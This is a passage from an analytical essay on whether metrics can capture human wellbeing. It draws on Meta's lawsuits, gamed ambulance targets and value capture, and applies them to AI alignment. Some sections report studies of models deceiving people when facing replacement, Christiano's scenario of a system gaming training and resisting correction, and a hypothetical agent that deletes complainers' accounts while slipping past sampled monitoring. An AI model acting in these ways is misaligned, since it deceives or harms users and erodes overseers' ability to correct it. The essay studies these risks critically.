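The First Amendment limits such laws. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, a federal appeals court found in 2024 that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, and California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them. A Minnesota law that took effect in July 2025 requires platforms to explain how they assess the quality of content, and to publish statistics on how heavily people use the service and details of large experiments on users. It does not require platforms to give opinions about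 speech, and it is much closer to the Knight-Georgetown proposals.

California's SB 243 requires companies that run "companion" chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service and to describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the data. Referrals are easy to count, but the count is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing how many users were in distress. If a company reports 5,000 referrals one year and 10,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, its software may detect distress better, or it may simply have more users. A regulator who rewarded low numbers would encourage companies to refer fewer people.

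One of Moehring and colleagues' proposals for recommendation systems would also suit assistants. It would require a company that trains its ranking by reinforcement learning to report how it constructed the reward. If OpenAI had published that information before releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, outsiders would have known that thumbs-up clicks had become part of the reward. Outsiders can test an assistant's behaviour themselves, as the ImpactBench team did, but they can't see what it was trained to maximise.

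### Internal surveys as evidence in court

Some of the best data on harm has come out through lawsuits. In the summer of 2021, researchers at Instagram ran the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey, which asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience, from unwanted sexual advances to seeing too many advertisements. Instagram had not intended to publish the researchers' slides, but they became a court exhibit in January 2024 (Instagram, 2024).

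The survey resembles what Moehring and colleagues later proposed. Instagram surveyed both ordinary users and a holdout group that had not received its wellbeing teams' changes from the first half of the year. The researchers wanted to detect a difference of one percentage point, which takes about 14,000 answers from each group for a problem that affects one person in ten. Each person answered questions about only five of the 22 problems, so the survey needed about 62,000 people per group. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, almost 240,000 people took part.

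Compared with the holdout group, fewer people with the new features had seen violent images that bothered them, and fewer had trouble posting. More of them worried about what Instagram did with their data. A company that can measure these outcomes can comply with a law that requires it to measure them.

Overall, 51.6% of people reported at least one of the five problems in the previous week. The list included crashes and excessive advertising, so this is not a rate of serious harm. Some individual results are more worrying. Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, compared with 14.6% of boys.

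Meta's public reports used a different measure, "prevalence", which is the share of views that go to posts that break Meta's rules. A low prevalence can be accurate but misleading. If one view in 2,000 is of a rule-breaking post, a teenager who sees 2,000 posts a week will see one such post a week on average. If those posts are scattered at random, 63% of teenagers who see that many posts will see at least one in a given week. Prevalence also doesn't count harm from posts the rules allow, such as a friend's flattering holiday photo that makes someone feel bad.

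The difference between Meta's public and internal numbers became a theme of the trials against the company in 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former head of a safety team there, testified that young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta admitted (OPB, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*). He told a Tennessee jury that Meta had restricted the findings of one large study even inside the company (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*).

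A New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's law against unfair practices 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment* (2026) then held that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and that its prevalence reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young people. One expert witness explained that such reports measure how well Meta detects problems, not how common the problems are. The reports were also hard to find on the app, where a reader had to go through a menu, then "help", then the community guidelines.

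Evidence that people had bad experiences does not show how those experiences affected them. To assess the effects, the First Judicial District Court relied partly on an expert's analysis of a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. He concluded that 26% of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. He adjusted for other factors in the survey, but unhappy teenagers may spend more time online for reasons the survey did not record. Meta's experts said the research did not establish causation, but the judge found the state's witnesses more persuasive. A published experiment that randomly withheld features from teenagers for a year would have been better evidence than either side had.

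New Mexico's court ordered Meta to report twice a year on its compliance (Fortune, 2026). In late August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes an independent auditor with access to raw data, staff and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen, one of the Knight-Georgetown experts, objects that parents won't be able to judge the platform's safety for themselves.

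Companies also learned from the trials that measuring harm creates evidence against them. If a company never surveys teenagers about bullying, there are no survey results to use against it in court. When disclosure happens only through leaks and lawsuits, a company is safest knowing as little as possible. This is a strong reason to make measurement compulsory, which would remove the advantage of not asking.

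### Gaming and flattering numbers

Publishing a number also puts pressure on people to improve it by any means. England's ambulance services, like its emergency departments, had a target, which was to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The government published ratings that depended on it. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who study public services, reported in 2006 that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The share of calls that services classed as life-threatening varied from under 10% to over 50%, far too much to reflect differences between patients.

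A threshold makes it easy to improve a metric without improving the outcome. An ambulance service that must reach 75% of life-threatening calls in time might get 1,000 such calls, reaching 720 in time and another 60 less than a minute late. It could meet the target by changing 30 records, although no patient would see an ambulance any sooner. Similarly, a platform that had to keep harmful experiences below 10% could change the wording of its survey question, or send the survey to people who had just been chatting with friends.

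A company that chooses which measures to publish can mislead outsiders without falsifying anything. If it has a dozen measures of wellbeing, it can publish only the two that improved. Meta could report prevalence truthfully for years while asking more revealing questions in its own survey.

Scotland and Wales had the same eight-minute ambulance response target as England but did not name and shame services that missed it. Bevan and Richard Hamblin later found that reported response times improved much more in England. Some of that improvement was false, but probably not all of it, so public pressure seems to have made ambulances faster as well as leading services to manipulate their records.

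### Nguyen on expertise

In the essay "Transparency Is Surveillance", the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises an objection that would apply even if everyone were honest. He argues that transparency makes experts justify their decisions to people who lack their expertise and often can't follow their reasons. The experts must then either deceive the public by inventing a justification, or waste their expertise by making only decisions that outsiders can understand.

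Charities have faced this problem. Donors can easily understand what share of a charity's money goes on administration, so a charity may improve that figure by cutting experienced staff, and then do its work less well.

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o suggests how the same thing could happen with AI. If OpenAI had been required to publish its launch metrics, a manager who wanted to delay the update because expert testers felt uneasy about it would have had to explain to investors and reporters why the company was holding back a product with excellent scores.

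Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, and thinks that people should weigh this against the damage it does to expert judgement. The balance favours publication more for platforms than for, say, a hospital ward. Nguyen's argument is most convincing when experts are free to serve the public. Facebook's experts were not free to do this, and outsiders who could see how much weight the company gave to angry reactions might have strengthened the position of the staff who wanted to lower it.

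### Separate measures for steering and auditing

Much of the trouble comes from using the same metric to run a system and to judge it. A company could choose and publish its own metrics for ranking and bonuses, while an auditor would choose different measures to find out how people are doing. The auditor's measures would serve as held-out measures, as described earlier, but for public oversight and outside the company's control.

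The auditor could keep a pool of, say, 40 validated questions and draw five at random after the year ended. A company that prepared for one question would find it in the survey only one year in eight. The auditor would contact users directly and never give the company individual answers, so engineers could not train a model to predict them. A sixth question could stay the same every year to allow comparisons over time. Bevan and Hood recommended similar unpredictability for hospitals.

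This arrangement also partly answers Nguyen's objection, because staff could explain a difficult decision to an auditor who understood the subject. But an auditor whom the public can't check may become too friendly with the company, especially if the company pays the auditor. The sensible compromise is to keep raw data and business plans confidential and publish the questions, the sample sizes and all the results, including unfavorable ones. The Meta settlement provides for an auditor but apparently doesn't provide for publishing this information.

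Separation would not end gaming. If a large fine depends on the audit, a company will try to influence the answers, perhaps by showing people cheerful posts in the weeks when it expects a survey. Surveying a few people every day would make that harder. An auditor also needs the company's cooperation to set up a holdout. Regulators can run surveys without that cooperation, but the surveys can't distinguish an app's effects on people from differences in who chooses to use it. If users of the imaginary app turn out to be lonelier than average, its owners can reply that lonely people are more likely to sign up.

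## Whether metrics can capture human values at all

A good survey can show whether an app makes its users lonelier. Loneliness is relatively easy to measure, because people can usually tell whether they are lonely and nearly everyone agrees that it is bad. AI systems also affect things much harder to measure, such as whether people understand the world or make their own decisions. Critics doubt that numbers can represent these, and some think even perfect metrics would not be enough to align a system.

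### The argument from existing targets

Stray defends the use of metrics on two grounds. First, large-scale optimisation is happening anyway, so if nobody measures wellbeing, systems will keep optimising for clicks. Second, people can change an objective as they learn. In his example, a platform for gig workers whose incomes jump from week to week could measure how steady their pay is and share out work to smooth it, then turn to the workers' next concern. He connects this with "double-loop learning", which means pursuing a goal while regularly asking whether it is still the right one.

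Facebook's treatment of angry reactions supports both premises, since the company was already rewarding anger and did some good by stopping. But it doesn't show that maximising a wellbeing score would be better than maximising clicks. A flawed "wellbeing" target may even be harder to remove, because few people want to argue against wellbeing. Stray's argument supports measuring how systems affect people much more strongly than it supports maximising the result.

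Thomas and Uminsky treat metrics as a permanent hazard that companies have to manage, because every metric is a proxy, people will game it, and it usually favours the short term. The American bank Wells Fargo, for example, took cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) as a sign of long-term relationships, and pressed its staff to do more of it. This led staff to open 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent.

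Thomas and Uminsky also object that companies collect many online metrics in environments they designed to be addictive. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci compares recommendation software to a school cafeteria that offers children sweet, salty and fatty food and loads the next plate as soon as they finish the last. More precise records of what children eat there would not show what they would choose in a better cafeteria.

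Thomas and Uminsky would still use metrics. They recommend using several at once, combining them with qualitative accounts such as interviews, and involving the people the system affects. They support this advice with case studies rather than experiments. Interviews can reveal problems that extra metrics would miss, because a company can only count problems it already knows about. Expert testers were uneasy about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew, and their unease was a better guide than the metrics, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. Qualitative evidence helps only if someone has the authority to stop a launch without metrics to justify the decision.

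### What a well-chosen metric leaves unsolved

Alignment involves getting a system to pursue the chosen goal as well as choosing a good one. This is important because even a correct objective can be the wrong thing to train on. Stray doesn't overlook the problem, though someone who read only his essay's title might conclude that alignment is just a matter of choosing something prosocial to maximise.

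*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose doctors judge that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers commonly build such a judgement into training by penalising missed cases 99 times as heavily. The researchers trained one model on chest X-rays this way. They trained a second with no extra penalty and adjusted its predictions afterwards. The second model did better by the doctors' 99-to-1 standard at every stage of training, in every run. The researchers found the same problem in a common image-recognition task.

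Their explanation is that the penalty affects what the model learns as well as what it decides. If the true probability of pneumonia is q, a model that minimises the weighted penalty should report

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A scan with a 10% risk then gets a score of 92%, and one with a 50% risk gets 99%. Because these scores are so close, training does less to teach the model to tell the two patients apart. It is better to train the model to estimate the risk, q, accurately, then treat everyone whose risk is above 1%, the point at which the two mistakes have equal expected harm.

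In these two cases the metric was exactly right, yet using it as the training objective made the system worse by that same metric. The penalty doesn't always have this effect, since other researchers have improved results on standard tests by weighting it.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a broader argument against relying on metrics. Trial and error works well for goals that people can check quickly. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. The same method can't help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes it possible to try far more strategies, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can check quickly and goals they can't. Companies and governments would get better at raising reported life satisfaction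 than at helping people live well, and better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime.

Christiano expects people to repair their proxies until the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, and then to hand the repair work over to systems that are judged by something easy to measure. People might never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they would be getting richer.

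The three-week experiment with sycophantic assistants fits the first part of this argument, since people gave higher ratings to the assistant that left them less satisfied with their contact with others. But the researchers found this by asking a better question than how people rated the assistant, so the result supports Stray's view as much as Christiano's.

There are two good replies to the later steps. Carl Shulman argues in the comments on Christiano's essay that the slow decline is unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo damage such as click-maximising feeds, and if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano's own median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

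The other reply is that people usually notice when a formula gives silly results. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan his diet, it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he went back to eating normally. Dantzig could catch these errors because the results were absurd and he had to agree to follow the diet. Errors in a feed are harder to catch because it shows people plausible posts without asking anyone to approve them. Christiano has identified a real tendency, but his prediction that people will lose the ability to correct it is much less certain.

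### When a score replaces the aim

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries that a metric can change what people want, whereas the critics so far assume that people know what they want and the metric fails to capture it. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two friends who, on holiday, refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps were more important than art or friendship. In an interview quoted in *Value Capture in Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), he says that people with rich and subtle values meet a simplified version of them, usually a number, and "the simplified version takes over".

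Nguyen's main evidence is a study of American law schools by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, students compared schools with different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving a local community, and this made many of them think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings appeared, most simply tried to get into the "best" school. The schools had little choice but to pursue a higher rank, because donations and applications fell when their rank did, but most students seemed to care about the ranking itself.

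Value capture differs from Goodhart's law. When a proxy fails in the ordinary way, people still have the original aim to compare it with, but after value capture they may no longer notice a gap. Nguyen thinks this does harm because people need to adjust their values to their own lives. He was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder rocks, and happy once he started looking for elegant movements instead. An institution's metric has to be the same for everybody, so it can't be adjusted to each person. Nguyen thinks consent doesn't solve the problem either, because people who adopt a ready-made value have little control over its details, much as when they accept a software licence.

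Engineers may be at greater risk than users, because users never see most of the numbers in a ranking formula. Nguyen calls it "application capture" when a group still states its original values but uses a metric to decide what those values require. Facebook seems to have done this when it judged a protective change by its effect on "meaningful social interactions".

Nguyen himself gives the best reply to his argument. Someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether she feels healthier, and drops the tracker if she doesn't is keeping the proxy under control. This is very close to Stray's advice to keep re-evaluating a metric. But Nguyen adds that many people who now live by their step count started out this way. His argument is therefore a reason to schedule the re-evaluation and assign it to people whose bonuses don't depend on the result.

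Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* goes further and argues that nobody can optimise a person's flourishing from outside. The essay draws on Aristotle, for whom flourishing is an activity, and on John Stuart Mill, who compared human nature to a tree that has to grow by its own inward forces. If directing your own life is part of living well, a system that made every right choice for you would take away an essential part of it. Data about past behaviour can't solve this problem, because it doesn't show who someone is trying to become.

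Laukkonen and colleagues reply that people can choose their own targets and authorise a system to help. Cosmos Institute anticipates this reply and doubts that it is enough. If Nina, the bus driver, tells her video app that she wants to be more cultured, the app can fill her feed with arthouse films without making her any more thoughtful about how she spends her evenings.

If this argument is right, no score can substitute for flourishing, and an assistant that takes decisions away from people to raise a score would be making a mistake. But Nina can't direct her life very well on three hours' sleep. Sleep, free time and friends are conditions for living well on almost any view, and a company can measure whether its product is taking them away.

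### Incentives and unequal information

Some researchers think people debating values are looking for the problem in the wrong place. Economists have long studied what happens when one party, the *principal*, gives a task to another, the *agent*, who may want something else or know something the principal doesn't. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compared designing an AI system to writing a contract, because in both it is hard to put the intended goal into terms that will guide behaviour. Several papers from 2026 develop the comparison.

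*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) identifies three separate sources of misalignment: a wrong objective, unequal information, and disagreement about whose interests count. Its example is software that predicts where crime will happen. The software learns from arrest data, which partly reflects where the police already go, so it sends them back to the same districts, where they make more arrests. Correcting the data would improve the objective, but residents still couldn't inspect the software, and the police and the people they stop might still want different things.

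LaCroix concludes that even a perfect objective would not guarantee alignment, and that the remedy must include institutions through which people can contest how a system works. This is convincing and fits the case of Meta, whose own surveys recorded far more bad experiences than its public reports suggested. He goes too far in claiming that, for complex goals, it is impossible in principle to measure how misaligned a system is. He argues that anyone who could measure the gap could use the measure to build a better proxy, but a loneliness survey can show that a feed has failed even though it is much too slow and expensive to use for ranking posts.

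*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the same economics to AI agents that delegate work to other AI agents. Its example is a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard a miner works. The miner finds either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one-third to two-thirds. On a fixed wage the miner has no reason to work hard, so the expected find is $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, hard work earns the miner about $33 more on average. If that is enough to persuade her, the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

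The bonus works because the owner can see the gold. If the miner could bring in a nugget from elsewhere, the owner would be paying for something worthless. Changing incentives therefore doesn't remove the need for a good measure, and may make a measure's faults more harmful.

The two papers disagree about where an AI system's conflicting aims come from. LaCroix says that an AI system has no values of its own, only objectives that people have specified badly. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody had given them, and some deceived people when facing replacement. Many of those experiments used artificial situations, so they are better evidence that models can behave this way than of how often they do. But if Rauba and colleagues are right, improving the objective that people specify will not always change what the system pursues.

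In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the wider economy, arguing that companies competing for profit and growth are unlikely to build systems that serve human wellbeing. They recommend non-profit ownership, among other reforms. Facebook's launch decisions show that commercial incentives can override a company's stated goals, but there is much less evidence that different ownership would be enough. A non-profit that ran a feed would still have to decide how to rank posts, and would need a way to tell whether it had ranked them well.

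### Can people always change the objective?

Stray answers the fear of runaway optimisation by saying that "there are always humans supervising and operating the AI system", who are free to change its objective. This prevents harm only if someone notices the problem in time and has both the power and the will to fix it. The damage done in the meantime also has to be tolerable.

A feed meets some of these conditions. Stray is right that people can correct it, since the company can change a weight whenever it likes and the software won't prevent this. But corrections often come years late. Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions, although staff had repeatedly proposed lower weights. Harm can also be slow to notice, because detecting a small effect on wellbeing takes a very large survey. And changing the formula doesn't give people back the sleep they lost or return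 political parties to a milder tone.

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) lists five reasons why people might fail to replace bad proxies, and three of them already apply to feeds. A company that acts alone may lose ground to competitors. Those who profit can lobby against regulation, as Facebook did in 2019, spending $17 million to lobby the US government. And it can be unclear whether a system is doing harm, because the easily measured numbers keep improving.

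AI agents that act for days with little supervision are a harder test of a metric. Suppose the owners of the imaginary app tell an agent to reduce complaints, and it takes 2,000 actions over five days. Three of those actions delete the accounts of people who complain a lot. If a supervisor reads a random 5% of the actions, the chance of seeing at least one deletion is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Complaints fall, so the owners can't detect the problem from the metric. Changing the objective later won't restore the deleted accounts.

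The supervisor could instead use software to check every action. If the software has an independent 90% chance of catching each harmful action, there is still a 27% chance that at least one of the three gets through. Checking is also difficult when agents delegate. Rauba and colleagues point out that each agent sees information its supervisor doesn't, and that an agent may produce its explanation of a decision afterwards instead of recording how it decided.

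The owners' freedom to correct the agent is more useful if they keep backups and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. This makes the agent slower, and someone has to work out in advance which actions are irreversible. Stray's reply is still reasonable for an agent restricted this way. But the right to change an agent's goal next week is not much protection if it can delete accounts, spend money or send messages without approval.

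Clarke's other two reasons are that society may come to depend on the systems and that the systems may oppose correction. Christiano takes opposition seriously because a system that wanted influence for its own sake would try to score well in training so that it would be used. It could score the same as a system that wanted what its designers intended, so the designers could not tell from a better score which one they had. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he adds that people who had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees could not go back, because the combined system would be far more powerful than they were. This remains speculative, but Stray's reassurance was about narrow systems with one job and was not meant to cover such a case.

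### Alternatives to maximising a metric

One alternative is to build systems that remain uncertain about what people want. Cosmos Institute summarises a well-known proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for an AI system that tries to satisfy human values. The system starts out unsure what those values are and learns about them mainly from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting. Suppose an assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that blocking Nina's video app at midnight would be worth 10 points to her, and a 20% chance that it would lose her 30. Blocking the app without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the assistant asks first and Nina knows what she wants, she will refuse when the block would be bad for her, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

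The assistant has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. At 99% certainty, acting alone is worth 9.6, while asking is worth only about 9.4 if Nina wrongly refuses one good suggestion in twenty. The approach therefore depends on the assistant's confidence being justified, and developers can test this only with some measure of whether people were better off. Behaviour is also doubtful evidence when earlier software has helped to shape it, as with Nina's viewing history.

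Developers can also write principles in ordinary language. Laukkonen and colleagues describe *Constitutional AI*, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles and developers use the results for training. Written principles can include exceptions that a formula would lose. For example, developers could instruct an assistant to encourage people to see their friends, but not to lecture someone whose friend has just died. Outsiders can also read and dispute the principles. However, training still requires judging whether each answer follows them, and that judgement is a proxy. Principles such as "respect the user's autonomy" are also hard to judge consistently, and experts disagreed about similar behaviours in ImpactBench conversations.

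O'Neill and colleagues prefer limits to targets. They want AI to meet several minimum standards at once, without pushing any one result to an extreme or letting a gain in one area make up for a failure in another. Suppose one feed scores 90 for enjoyment, 90 for learning and 30 for sleep, while another scores 60 on all three. The first feed has the higher total, 210 to 180, but a minimum of 50 on each measure rules it out.

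Limits protect people from the worst trade-offs and are easier to agree on than an ideal. But every standard needs a measure, and thresholds encourage gaming, as England's ambulance target did. Limits also don't settle which of the acceptable feeds to show. O'Neill and colleagues would also limit AI systems' autonomy, by favouring tools that people direct over agents that act on their own. That would avoid much of the difficulty of supervision but give up much of what makes agents useful.

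The last of the four options is to use metrics only for monitoring and never in training or ranking. This is the most practical option because the metric has to meet the fewest requirements. A survey that is too slow to guide a feed's ranking and too crude to define a good life can still be accurate enough to show that something has gone wrong.

It is hard to keep a wellbeing score as only a monitor. Nguyen gives the example of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intent on moving up the list, even though no reward depended on their rank. Staff who see a wellbeing score on a dashboard every morning could easily become just as intent on raising it, which is another reason to leave the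 score with an outside auditor.
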